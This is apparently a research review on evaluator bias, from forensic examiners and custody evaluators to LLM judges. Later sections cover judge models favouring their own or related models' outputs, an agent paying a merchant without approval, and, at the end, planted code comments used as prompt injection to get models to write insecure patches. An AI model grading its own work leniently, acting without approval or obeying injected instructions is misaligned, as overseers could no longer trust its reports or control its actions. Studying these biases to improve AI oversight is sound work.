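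In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used this mistake to mislead five other experts, who had an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year, without knowing when. A colleague then asked each of them to look at a pair of prints during ordinary work and said it was the pair the FBI had got wrong.

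In fact, each expert was looking at prints from one of their own old cases, which they had declared a definite match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who were not told the Madrid story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. The experts could take as long as they liked and use their normal equipment, and they were told to ignore the background and concentrate on the prints. Only one again judged the prints a match. Of the other four, three said that the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

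The study had only five participants and no control group that re-examined old prints without a misleading story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves anyway, so it is impossible to say how many of the four who changed their minds would have done so without hearing about Madrid. Dror and Charlton reported a better-controlled study later in 2006, in which six experts each re-examined eight of their past decisions, including some without any misleading context. Four of the six were inconsistent at least once, but the effect looks smaller because most individual decisions stayed the same.

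Dror found a similar problem in DNA analysis. In a gang-rape case, the original analysts had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. They knew that another man accused of the rape had implicated him. In 2011 Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian gave the same DNA results to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the other man's accusation. One agreed with the original conclusion, four found the evidence inconclusive, and twelve excluded the suspect. Different laboratory practices could account for some of the disagreement, but the study at least showed that the data could be interpreted in more than one way.

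Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, emotional stories made university students more likely to declare a match between ambiguous fingerprints but had little effect when the prints clearly did or did not match. McAuliff and Arter's specialists likewise agreed about the obviously bad interview. An evaluator's performance on easy cases may therefore be a poor guide to their bias on hard ones, and a developer who tests a judge model only on obvious misconduct could overestimate its fairness.

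Evidence that an examiner will need later can bias an earlier decision. Before comparing two fingerprints, an examiner must decide whether the one from the crime scene is clear enough to use. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, had examiners make that decision with and without a suspect's print beside it. Examiners were more inclined to call the crime-scene print suitable when they were shown a print from a different finger. The suspect's print should not affect this decision, because it can't make the crime-scene print any clearer.

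### Seeing bias in other people

Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants in their experiment their scores so they could compare them with everyone else's. Few seem to have concluded that they were prone to bias themselves. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, experts who worked for public bodies named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named veterans. This tendency to recognise a bias in others while missing it in oneself is called the bias blind spot.

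Surveys have found the same pattern in much larger groups. Jeff Kukucka, Saul Kassin, Patricia Zapf and Dror surveyed 403 forensic examiners around the world in a study published in 2017. About seven in ten considered bias a concern in forensic science as a whole, about half in their own specialty, and only about a quarter in their own judgements. In a companion survey of 1,099 mental health professionals who evaluate people for courts, more respondents acknowledged bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

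These answers don't prove that any particular respondent was wrong, since some may well be less biased than their peers, but that can't be true of nearly all of them. This matters because the professional guidelines leave much to the conflicted evaluator's own judgement, and the surveys suggest that many evaluators will sincerely conclude they have nothing to worry about.

### How little is known about custody evaluators

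Most of this evidence concerns criminal cases. Murrie and Boccaccini randomly assigned risk assessors to opposing sides, but no experiment has randomly assigned custody evaluators to work for the mother or the father. Nor has anyone measured how much more favourably a therapist rates a former patient than an independent evaluator would. The rule against serving as both therapist and evaluator relies on arguments by people such as Greenberg and Shuman and on studies of other professions.

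Experiments have tested whether irrelevant or misleading details affect custody evaluators. The largest, *The Influence of Divorcing Mothers' Demeanor on Custody Evaluators' Assessment* (Hardesty, Hans and colleagues, 2015), gave 603 evaluators short fictional cases in which a mother alleged domestic violence. The researchers varied the details, including whether the mother was hostile or pleasant. Her manner was the most consistent predictor of whether the evaluators believed her and what they recommended. Hostility is arguably relevant to how well a mother would cooperate with the father, but it is much less obviously relevant to whether he hit her, and a woman whose husband has been violent may have good reason to be angry.

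*The effects of domestic violence allegations on custody evaluators' recommendations* (Hans, Hardesty and colleagues, 2014), by the same group of researchers, found a different weakness in evaluators. Most did not distinguish well enough between violence that erupts during arguments and violence that is part of one partner's effort to control the other. This failure, which stricter independence rules would do nothing to correct, could endanger mothers and children after a separation.

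Other studies are less conclusive. *Factors associated with child custody evaluators' recommendations* (2013) compared the beliefs and backgrounds of 465 evaluators with their recommendations in cases of partner violence. Such a survey can show that evaluators who distrust mothers' allegations make different recommendations from other evaluators, but it can't establish that the distrust causes the difference.

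*Gender discrimination in Swedish family courts* (Ngaosuvan, Hagberg and Sikström, 2024) reports an experiment with only 29 evaluators. Everyone read about one capable parent and one weaker parent, who had a history of depression and had forgotten to collect the child from kindergarten five times. The weaker parent was the father for half the evaluators and the mother for the others. Five of 13 evaluators recommended that the child live with both parents when the mother was the weaker parent, compared with 1 of 15 when the father was.

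Ngaosuvan and colleagues reported this difference as statistically significant, with a 4% probability of one so large arising by chance alone. But their test is unreliable with so few people, and an exact calculation from the same numbers gives about 7%. The participants also decided alone after reading a 567-word summary, whereas Swedish evaluators normally meet the family and discuss the case with colleagues. The result is worth following up in a larger study, but it is a poor basis for changing the law.

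### Asking evaluators to think harder

Telling evaluators about bias and asking them to resist it is unlikely to be enough. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators, when asked about bias, often named willpower and introspection as ways to correct it. But introspection is unlikely to correct an influence that people don't notice. In Dror's study, explicit instructions to ignore the story about Madrid did not prevent it from influencing fingerprint experts.

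Giving evaluators a specific mental exercise has worked little better. Otzipka and Volbert review experiments in which Sauerland and colleagues induced allegiance with letters from the defence or the prosecution. The experimenters then asked some participants to consider information both for and against a witness's reliability, and gave others three alternative accounts of what might have happened. Neither exercise reduced the bias. Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative account before participants read the file. They found a very small effect, and only after pooling two experiments.

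Otzipka and Volbert tested a more elaborate technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed for intelligence work. The evaluator makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. In the abuse case, the child might be describing a real experience, lying, or repeating something an adult had suggested. The evaluator marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation and removes evidence that fits them all equally well. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it.

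Filling in the table had no significant effect on either the credibility ratings or the choice of evidence, although in theory it should force someone working for the defence to confront evidence that supports the child. The gap in evidence scores between the defence's experts and the victim's lawyer's experts was slightly wider among participants who used the table, but chance could easily explain that.

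The comparison was demanding because the other participants were also following the German rule that evaluators must consider alternative explanations. The experiment therefore suggests that a more structured way of considering alternatives adds little once a one-sided briefing has biased evaluators, but it can't show that considering alternatives is useless.

### Hiding information and revealing it in order

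Blinding means withholding information from people who couldn't ignore it if they knew it. Medical researchers, for example, keep doctors from knowing which patients received the real drug. A fingerprint examiner likewise doesn't need to know that a suspect has confessed. Withholding the confession doesn't make the examiner less accurate, and it keeps the fingerprint evidence independent of the confession. Otherwise, a jury may count the confession twice, once when the police report it and again through its influence on the examiner.

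Some information can bias an examiner but is too useful to withhold altogether. For these cases, forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which the examiner receives information. It requires a second person, usually called a case manager, who reads the whole file and decides what to pass on.

In a fingerprint case, the manager first gives the examiner only the print from the crime scene, with technical details such as the surface it came from. The examiner decides whether the print is clear enough to use, marks its distinctive features and records how confident they are. The manager hands over the suspect's print only after these steps, and the examiner then compares the two and records a conclusion. The manager provides any other case information last, and only if it is necessary. The examiner can revise an earlier judgement at any stage, but the original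 stays in the file beside the revision and the reason for it.

Examining the unknown print before the suspect's prevents the examiner from working backwards from a known answer. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find a matching ridge in a blurred part of the unknown one, where they would otherwise have seen nothing. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues' experiment directly supports this step, since the presence of a second print affected decisions about the first. There is less evidence for the complete procedure. The finding that context biases examiners is a good reason to remove it, but doesn't show how many wrong conclusions a laboratory would avoid by doing so.

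A developer could apply the same procedure to a judge model at little expense. The judge would score the target's actions before reading the target's own explanation and again afterward, and the software would keep both scores.

Hiding the client from an expert is harder, because lawyers normally choose and brief their own experts. In 2010 the law professor Christopher Robertson proposed having an intermediary choose and brief the experts instead, so that they wouldn't know which side was paying. This would remove the cue that Murrie and Boccaccini manipulated. A lawyer could still discard an unfavourable report and ask for another, unless the court also learned about the first.

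Custody evaluations are even harder to blind, because an evaluator who interviews the parents learns which is the mother and which is the father. Ngaosuvan and colleagues describe a proposal to divide the work between two teams. The first team would meet the family and write a report that masked details such as the parents' sex, age and profession. The second, preferably in another location, would make the recommendation from that report.

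The division would protect the second team from some stereotypes, but the first team would still decide what to include. If its members disliked the mother's manner, they might fill the report with her angry remarks and leave out the father's. McAuliff and Arter found bias in the choice of evidence, as did Otzipka and Volbert. Masking may also remove important information. A parent's job shouldn't count just because it makes a good impression, but it is relevant if the parent works every night.

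### Test cases that look like real ones

Blinding is meant to prevent bias, and laboratories can measure the errors that remain by using blind test cases. Laboratories have long tested their staff with samples whose true answers are known, but an analyst who recognises a test may take more care than usual. In a blind test, the laboratory disguises the sample as ordinary work. For example, someone prepares a fake crime-scene print from a known finger, invents a case number and paperwork, and submits the print through the normal channel. The laboratory can then compare the analyst's conclusion with the true answer.

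The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas runs one of the best-known blind testing programmes. Its staff reported in 2020 that they had submitted 973 blind samples over about three years, in fields including fingerprints, firearms and toxicology. Analysts had completed 901 and identified 51 as tests. The discovery rate was low because the laboratory's case managers already handled contact between the police and the analysts. An invented case would be much harder to hide in a small laboratory where analysts speak to detectives every day.

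Blind tests work best when someone knows the right answer, as a crime laboratory does when it prepares a test print from a known finger. Custody evaluations are harder to test this way because nobody can be certain which arrangement is right for an invented family. Even in a crime laboratory, the results depend on how difficult the samples are. A programme that used only clear prints could record almost no errors while its analysts were making mistakes on smudged prints in real cases.

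Developers can test a judge model by planting known misconduct among the sessions it grades, but they may find it hard to disguise the tests. The Houston analysts noticed about one test in eighteen, and a model trained on many texts about AI testing could recognise a larger share.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most of the remedies described so far change what an evaluator knows. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists (2013) instead changed who chose the evaluator, who paid, and what happened after the evaluation. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an independent audit every year. The factory normally chose and paid the auditor.

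The rules against abuse were already fairly strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when measuring the pollution at a typical textile plant properly would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

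The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

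In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' fees to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

Toward the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit.

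The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. The factories seem to have taken the more honest reports seriously, because their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

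Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid it. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest people. Higher pay alone can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its factories. The comparison is less precise when it adjusts for real differences in pollution, because that requires the engineers' readings, and there were far fewer of those.

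An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, whereas many of Murrie and Boccaccini's experts apparently believed their scores were fair. Better incentives can persuade someone to stop lying, but may do little to correct a bias that person doesn't recognize. For AI evaluation, the auditor trial is therefore more relevant to the commercial pressures on developers, and on the outside evaluators they pay, than to a judge model that is lenient because of its training. Rechecking a random sample is useful in both situations because it exposes errors, whether intended or not.

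In this trial, Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each part of the new system contributed. Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks all began together at the same factories, and there were too few factories to test them separately. A regulator that adopted only central payment would not know from these results whether to expect most of the benefit or almost none.

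The bonuses for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence about their effect. At that point, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system, with no similar jump under the old one. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this was a comparison between years, not a randomised test, and it assumes that nothing else changed at those factories when the second year began.

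The evidence about rechecks is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative. Among factories still under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the engineers had recently visited another of their clients. The auditors may have realised that someone could check their work anywhere, which would suggest that the threat of a recheck improves accuracy on its own.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with some rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, an honest auditor would lose money by taking them. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the trial tested the parts only in combination.

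## Experiments on models grading their own answers

Unlike the experts in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment, who scored files about strangers, a judge model may have to score its own writing. Researchers have spent several years trying to measure whether models score their own work more leniently. Most of their experiments use ordinary tasks, such as summarising news or solving maths problems, which are easy to repeat and sometimes have answers that a computer can check.

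Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. A high rate of choosing its own answers isn't enough to show this bias, because a strong model should nearly always prefer its answers to a weak model's. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality, and their estimates of self-preference have depended heavily on which one they used.

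### A judge that recognises its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. In one test it had to say which summary it had written, and in another which was better. The researchers recorded the model's confidence in its choice, asked again with the summaries in the opposite order, and averaged the two figures. They asked twice because GPT-3.5 reversed its preference 58% of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

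On this scale, 0.5 means no preference. GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries was 0.71 on one set of articles and 0.91 on the other. Human readers chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries was slightly above 0.5 on one set and slightly below it on the other, and Llama 2's was close to 0.5. GPT-4 was also the most accurate at recognising its own summaries, at 73.5%.

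This pattern suggested that models might favour their own summaries because they recognised them. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, GPT-3.5's recognition score on one set of articles rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Across many fine-tuned versions, the two scores had a roughly linear relationship, rising and falling together. The fine-tuned versions didn't seem to write better summaries, because judges had no general preference for their summaries over the original model's.

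Panickssery and colleagues called this initial evidence of a causal link between recognition and preference, but the two scores could also agree without one causing the other. Both questions asked for a "1" or a "2" about the same two summaries, and a model trained to choose in a particular way may keep choosing that way whatever the question is. As a control, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and the scores of these versions fell on the same line. GPT-3.5 trained on length, for example, scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on one set of articles.

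The study also had limited evidence of the summaries' quality, because human readers had rated only a sample of them and a summary has no correct answer to check it against. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a model is right to prefer its own summary when that summary is better.

### Questions with a correct answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided disputes about answer quality by using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, which a computer can mark. They tested eleven judge models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models.

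Much of the apparent self-preference was good judgement. When only one of two maths answers was right and the model chose its own, the largest Qwen model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct 97% of the time and the largest Llama model 95%. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging other models' solutions, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task.

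To measure harmful self-preference, Chen and colleagues counted how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these cases in maths and 73% in the multiple-choice test. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were generally more likely to choose their own answer over the right one.

The 97% figure would reassure someone who wanted to rank models, because most of the judge's votes for itself were deserved. A developer looking for dangerous behaviour cares more about the 86%, because the judge's main job there is to detect the target's failures.

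### Wrong answers by another author

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed to a possible flaw in the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues had measured harmful self-preference only on questions that the judge had itself answered incorrectly. On those questions the judge may be guessing, and it may choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

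The remedy is a control in which neither answer is the judge's own. For each question the judge got wrong, the researchers found another model that had also got it wrong. They showed the judge that model's wrong answer beside the same right answer, and compared its choices with those it had made when the wrong answer was its own.

Suppose a judge model fails 100 history questions that a rival answered correctly. Shown both answers to each question, it picks its own 60% of the time. To check whether this is favouritism, the researchers replace its answers with a third model's wrong answers to the same questions, and it picks those 55% of the time. Only the difference of 5 percentage points can be due to authorship, and with 100 questions that difference could be chance.

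Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Another of the four, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), had measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's score for its own answer and the verdict of neutral models. Across 37,448 comparisons, the correction accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% that might be due to authorship. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

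The average hides large differences between models. These are some of the results, with the judge's votes measured as the average probability it gave to the worse answer:

| Judge model and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54% | 20 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65% | 23 points | 58 |
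| Gemma 2-9B, maths | 41% | −2 points | 106 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, multiple choice | 19% | −13 points | 210 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points | 59 |

About a third of the original effect remained for the two large models at the top of the table, although they had made so few mistakes that the estimates are rough. The small models' bias disappeared or reversed. GPT-4's bias also reversed on the summarising task that had started the discussion, where it was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. The GPT-4 result needs some caution because the researchers used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to decide which summaries were inferior.

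Other models' wrong answers might have been easier or harder to reject than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by limiting the comparison to wrong answers that matched the judge's, and then to models of similar overall ability. The results were similar but less precise.

The correction is a sound way to measure the effect of authorship, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. In the invented example, the judge still picked the wrong answer 60 times out of 100. A model that grades itself will have this problem on the questions it got wrong, which is where its grading matters most. A separate judge with different weak spots would therefore be useful even if models never favored answers because they had written them.

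### Strong judges that remain biased

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference on such questions by comparing answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no other role in the study, scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point.

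Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against others of equal quality. The researchers counted a vote for itself only if the model chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted how often the same model chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

| Judge model | Chose its own answer | Baseline without its own answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
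| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine clearly disfavoured themselves, and the other three were close to neutral. A developer therefore can't assume a model will be lenient with itself. Undue severity is a safer error than leniency when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, but it would still distort a comparison between two models, for example by making a new version look more dangerous than a competitor's model.

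Some judges may appear neutral only because they are guessing. Yang and colleagues tested for this by giving each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was much better. Thirteen of the 20 models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points in the equal-quality comparison, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were roughly neutral. Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian judges", a label that implies an intent they didn't test. The results do show that a judge can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one and still be biased for or against its own answer when both are equally good.

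The method can count a general preference for a style as self-preference, which could account for some of these differences. Yang and colleagues say their baseline removes such preferences, but either answer in a pair of outside answers can be the target, so a judge that always preferred longer answers would choose the target about half the time. If that judge also wrote long answers, it would choose its own more than half the time, and the difference would count as self-preference. The method also relies on two other models to judge which answers are equal in quality. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

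To reduce the bias, the study replaced a single overall verdict with five separate choices. The judge had to say which answer was more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer, and the answer chosen most often won. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across the four models tested this way. Much of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

Asking a judge model to reason before giving its verdict has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the effect was inconsistent, and the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. Similarly, in the experiments where human experts considered alternative explanations, they remained as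 partial as before.

### Grading with a detailed checklist

A developer could try to reduce a judge's bias by giving it a rubric, a list of specific criteria to mark as met or not met. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judge models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Some of the criteria were objective, including one set based on instructions such as "no commas" and another based on 5,685 tests of whether computer programs worked.

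The researchers counted how often a judge wrongly marked criteria as met when a model's output had failed them. They divided each judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B (an OpenAI model with downloadable weights) and 20 for GPT-5. The Gemma models' ratios were mostly close to 1. On instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

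A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds, because the ratio is high whenever a judge makes very few mistakes about other models. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20, while one that wrongly passes 40% and 60% has a ratio of 1.5, although the gaps are almost the same, at 19 and 20 percentage points. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of programs in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and it seldom made mistakes about other models' code. But if a developer used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5's own code, the score would still be too high.

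Good programmers also tend to make subtler mistakes, so GPT-5's failures could have been harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them, and compared only programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, whereas GPT-oss-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest. They also compared GPT-5 with a model of similar ability on criteria that both had failed, a check similar to Roytburg and colleagues' control. They report that self-preference shrank in some of these checks but did not disappear.

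The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Roytburg and colleagues found that authorship explained little of the bias on average, but more of it in some large models. GPT-5, which had the largest bias in Pombal and colleagues' study, is stronger than any judge Roytburg and colleagues tested. However, Yang and colleagues found no simple relation between a judge's strength and its bias, so a developer would have to measure its own judge's bias on its own kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, favoured its own programs in one study and strongly disfavoured its own general answers in another.

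Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. They had no objective answers for it, so they used the majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 points out of 100 more than the majority did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave its own answers nearly 11 points more, while both Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on other models'.

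Self-preference on HealthBench was greater for criteria that describe something undesirable, where the model loses points if the judge finds it in the answer. It was also greater for criteria about communication and when to refer someone to emergency care than for those about factual accuracy. This is a concern for safety tests because their criteria usually describe undesirable behaviour and often require a judgement about tone or context. A criterion such as "misled the manager" in the furniture test does both.

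Self-preference was considerably weaker when a judge marked an answer against a rubric than when it chose between its own answer and a rival's. Giving an answer a single overall score worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the comparison with a rival answer.

Using a panel of judges also reduced the bias. When five models from different families voted on the programming tests, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20 to about 4. The judges' accuracy did more to reduce the bias than the variety of families. Some bias remained, partly because the judges made the same mistakes. They agreed with one another more than expected by chance even on criteria that every model had failed, where any disagreement meant that some judges were wrong.

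### Does hiding the author help?

If self-preference depends on recognition, a developer could reduce it by disguising who wrote each output. Pombal and colleagues found some evidence of this dependence. They asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On the programming tests, the average ratio was 1.9 for outputs the judges correctly claimed and 0.7 for those they failed to recognise. However, the judges may have claimed programs because they thought them correct, so their approval may explain the recognition rather than the reverse.

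Hiding models' names alone does little to stop them from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and an outside panel ranked the same answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of rankings. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

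We would expect this if the judge agrees with the content. A model that recommends a treatment when it answers a question will probably also rate that treatment highly when it grades the answer, whether or not the answer is labeled with its author's name. Most people would do the same. The disagreement with the panel doesn't by itself prove that the judge is wrong.

### Favouritism towards relatives

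Developers often use an earlier model as the judge, as Anthropic did when Mythos 5 graded Mythos 5.1, so they also need to know whether a judge favours other models from its own family. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected answers by nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral to 596 requests. Three trained people rated each answer for qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy, and the nine models also rated every answer.

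The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and possible bonuses for its own answers and those of related models. If the judge scores a related model's answer higher than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score, the difference appears as a bonus for related models. Without the human scores, a judge would look biased if its related models simply gave better answers.

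OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave higher scores to other models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral models did not. The OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, while the smaller Llama model marked its own answers down. The increases were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But nearly all the average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so an increase of that size could change which of two leading models ranked higher.

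Spiliopoulou and colleagues assume that people and judge models share general preferences. If a family of models rates bulleted lists higher than people do, and also writes more of them, the equation will record that preference as family favouritism. The distinction may not matter much to a developer choosing a judge, since the score for a model from the judge's own family is too high in either case.

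The programming tests by Pombal and colleagues suggest that a model's relative can be nearly as biased in its favor as the model itself. GPT-5 had a ratio of 12 for GPT-oss-120B's failures, compared with 20 for its own. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5 (9) than with itself (6). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its smaller relative Claude Haiku 4.5 had ratios of 1.6 and 1.7 for each other, close to their ratios for themselves. But on the medical conversations, both Claude models graded each other slightly more harshly than they graded unrelated models.

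If these results carry over to safety tests, using the target model's predecessor as the judge instead of the target itself may remove little of the bias. A judge from a different developer may still resemble the target, because companies sometimes train a model on another company's outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured other models that behaved like them.

### From good answers to safe behaviour

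*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, calls it a conflict of interest for a model to judge safety-filtered versions of itself or its close relatives. This inference is reasonable, but nearly all the evidence for it concerns the quality or correctness of answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately left out potentially harmful requests. Chen and colleagues used problems with correct answers, and Yang and colleagues used everyday ones.

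The few checks made during actual safety grading have found less favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, compared the failure rates that different judges gave to each model family. It found no strong pattern of judges passing models from their own family more often. The exception was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was the only judge, and it also agreed least with human graders. The comparison could miss a small bias because it has no control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used.

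*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models acting as mental-health counsellors, also reports no sign of family favouritism, but its evidence is weaker. It used a small OpenAI model and a small Google model to judge whether each of the counsellors' messages was harmful. The two judges agreed on 60% of the messages from an OpenAI counsellor and 62% of those from a Google counsellor. The figures would also be similar if each judge were equally lenient with its own family. The low agreement is more worrying. For five of the eight counsellors, it was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so a developer's choice between these two judges could change its findings even if neither showed favouritism.

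A safety failure can also have a different cause from a wrong answer. A model that gets a maths problem wrong usually couldn't solve it, so it judges that problem badly. A model that pays the timber merchant without approval may understand the rule but break it under pressure from the merchant. In a fresh context, without that pressure, it might condemn the payment. But if it paid because it takes the manager's silence for consent, it would probably make the same mistake when grading. A developer can't tell which of these applies from experiments on summaries and maths problems.

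## Experiments on models judging their own actions

A developer can ask the target model to rate its payment to the timber merchant either in the session where it made the payment or in a fresh context. The model and the payment are the same either way, so a fair judge would give the same mark. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often give different marks.

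Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The action's wording stays the same, and only its place in the conversation changes. Unlike self-preference, this bias doesn't involve a rival answer, so researchers don't have to work out which of two answers was better.

### One action in three places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns from the user and the "assistant", which is the model itself. Khullar and colleagues used this structure to change who seemed to have acted. In the same-turn version, the model did a task and rated its work in a single reply. In the later-turn version, the work appeared as an earlier message from the assistant, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context version, the user's message presented the work as a proposal from an unnamed source.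 The model rated either correctness or risk out of ten.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

Two of the tasks involved patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The first used real bug reports from SWE-bench, a standard collection with tests for checking each fix. The researchers picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to repair, so that there would be plenty of plausible but wrong patches. The tests showed which patches worked, independently of the judge's assessment.

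For the second task, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. Planting text to manipulate a model in this way is called prompt injection. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model followed the advice and wrote a patch with a security flaw, then asked it how risky the patch was and whether to approve it.

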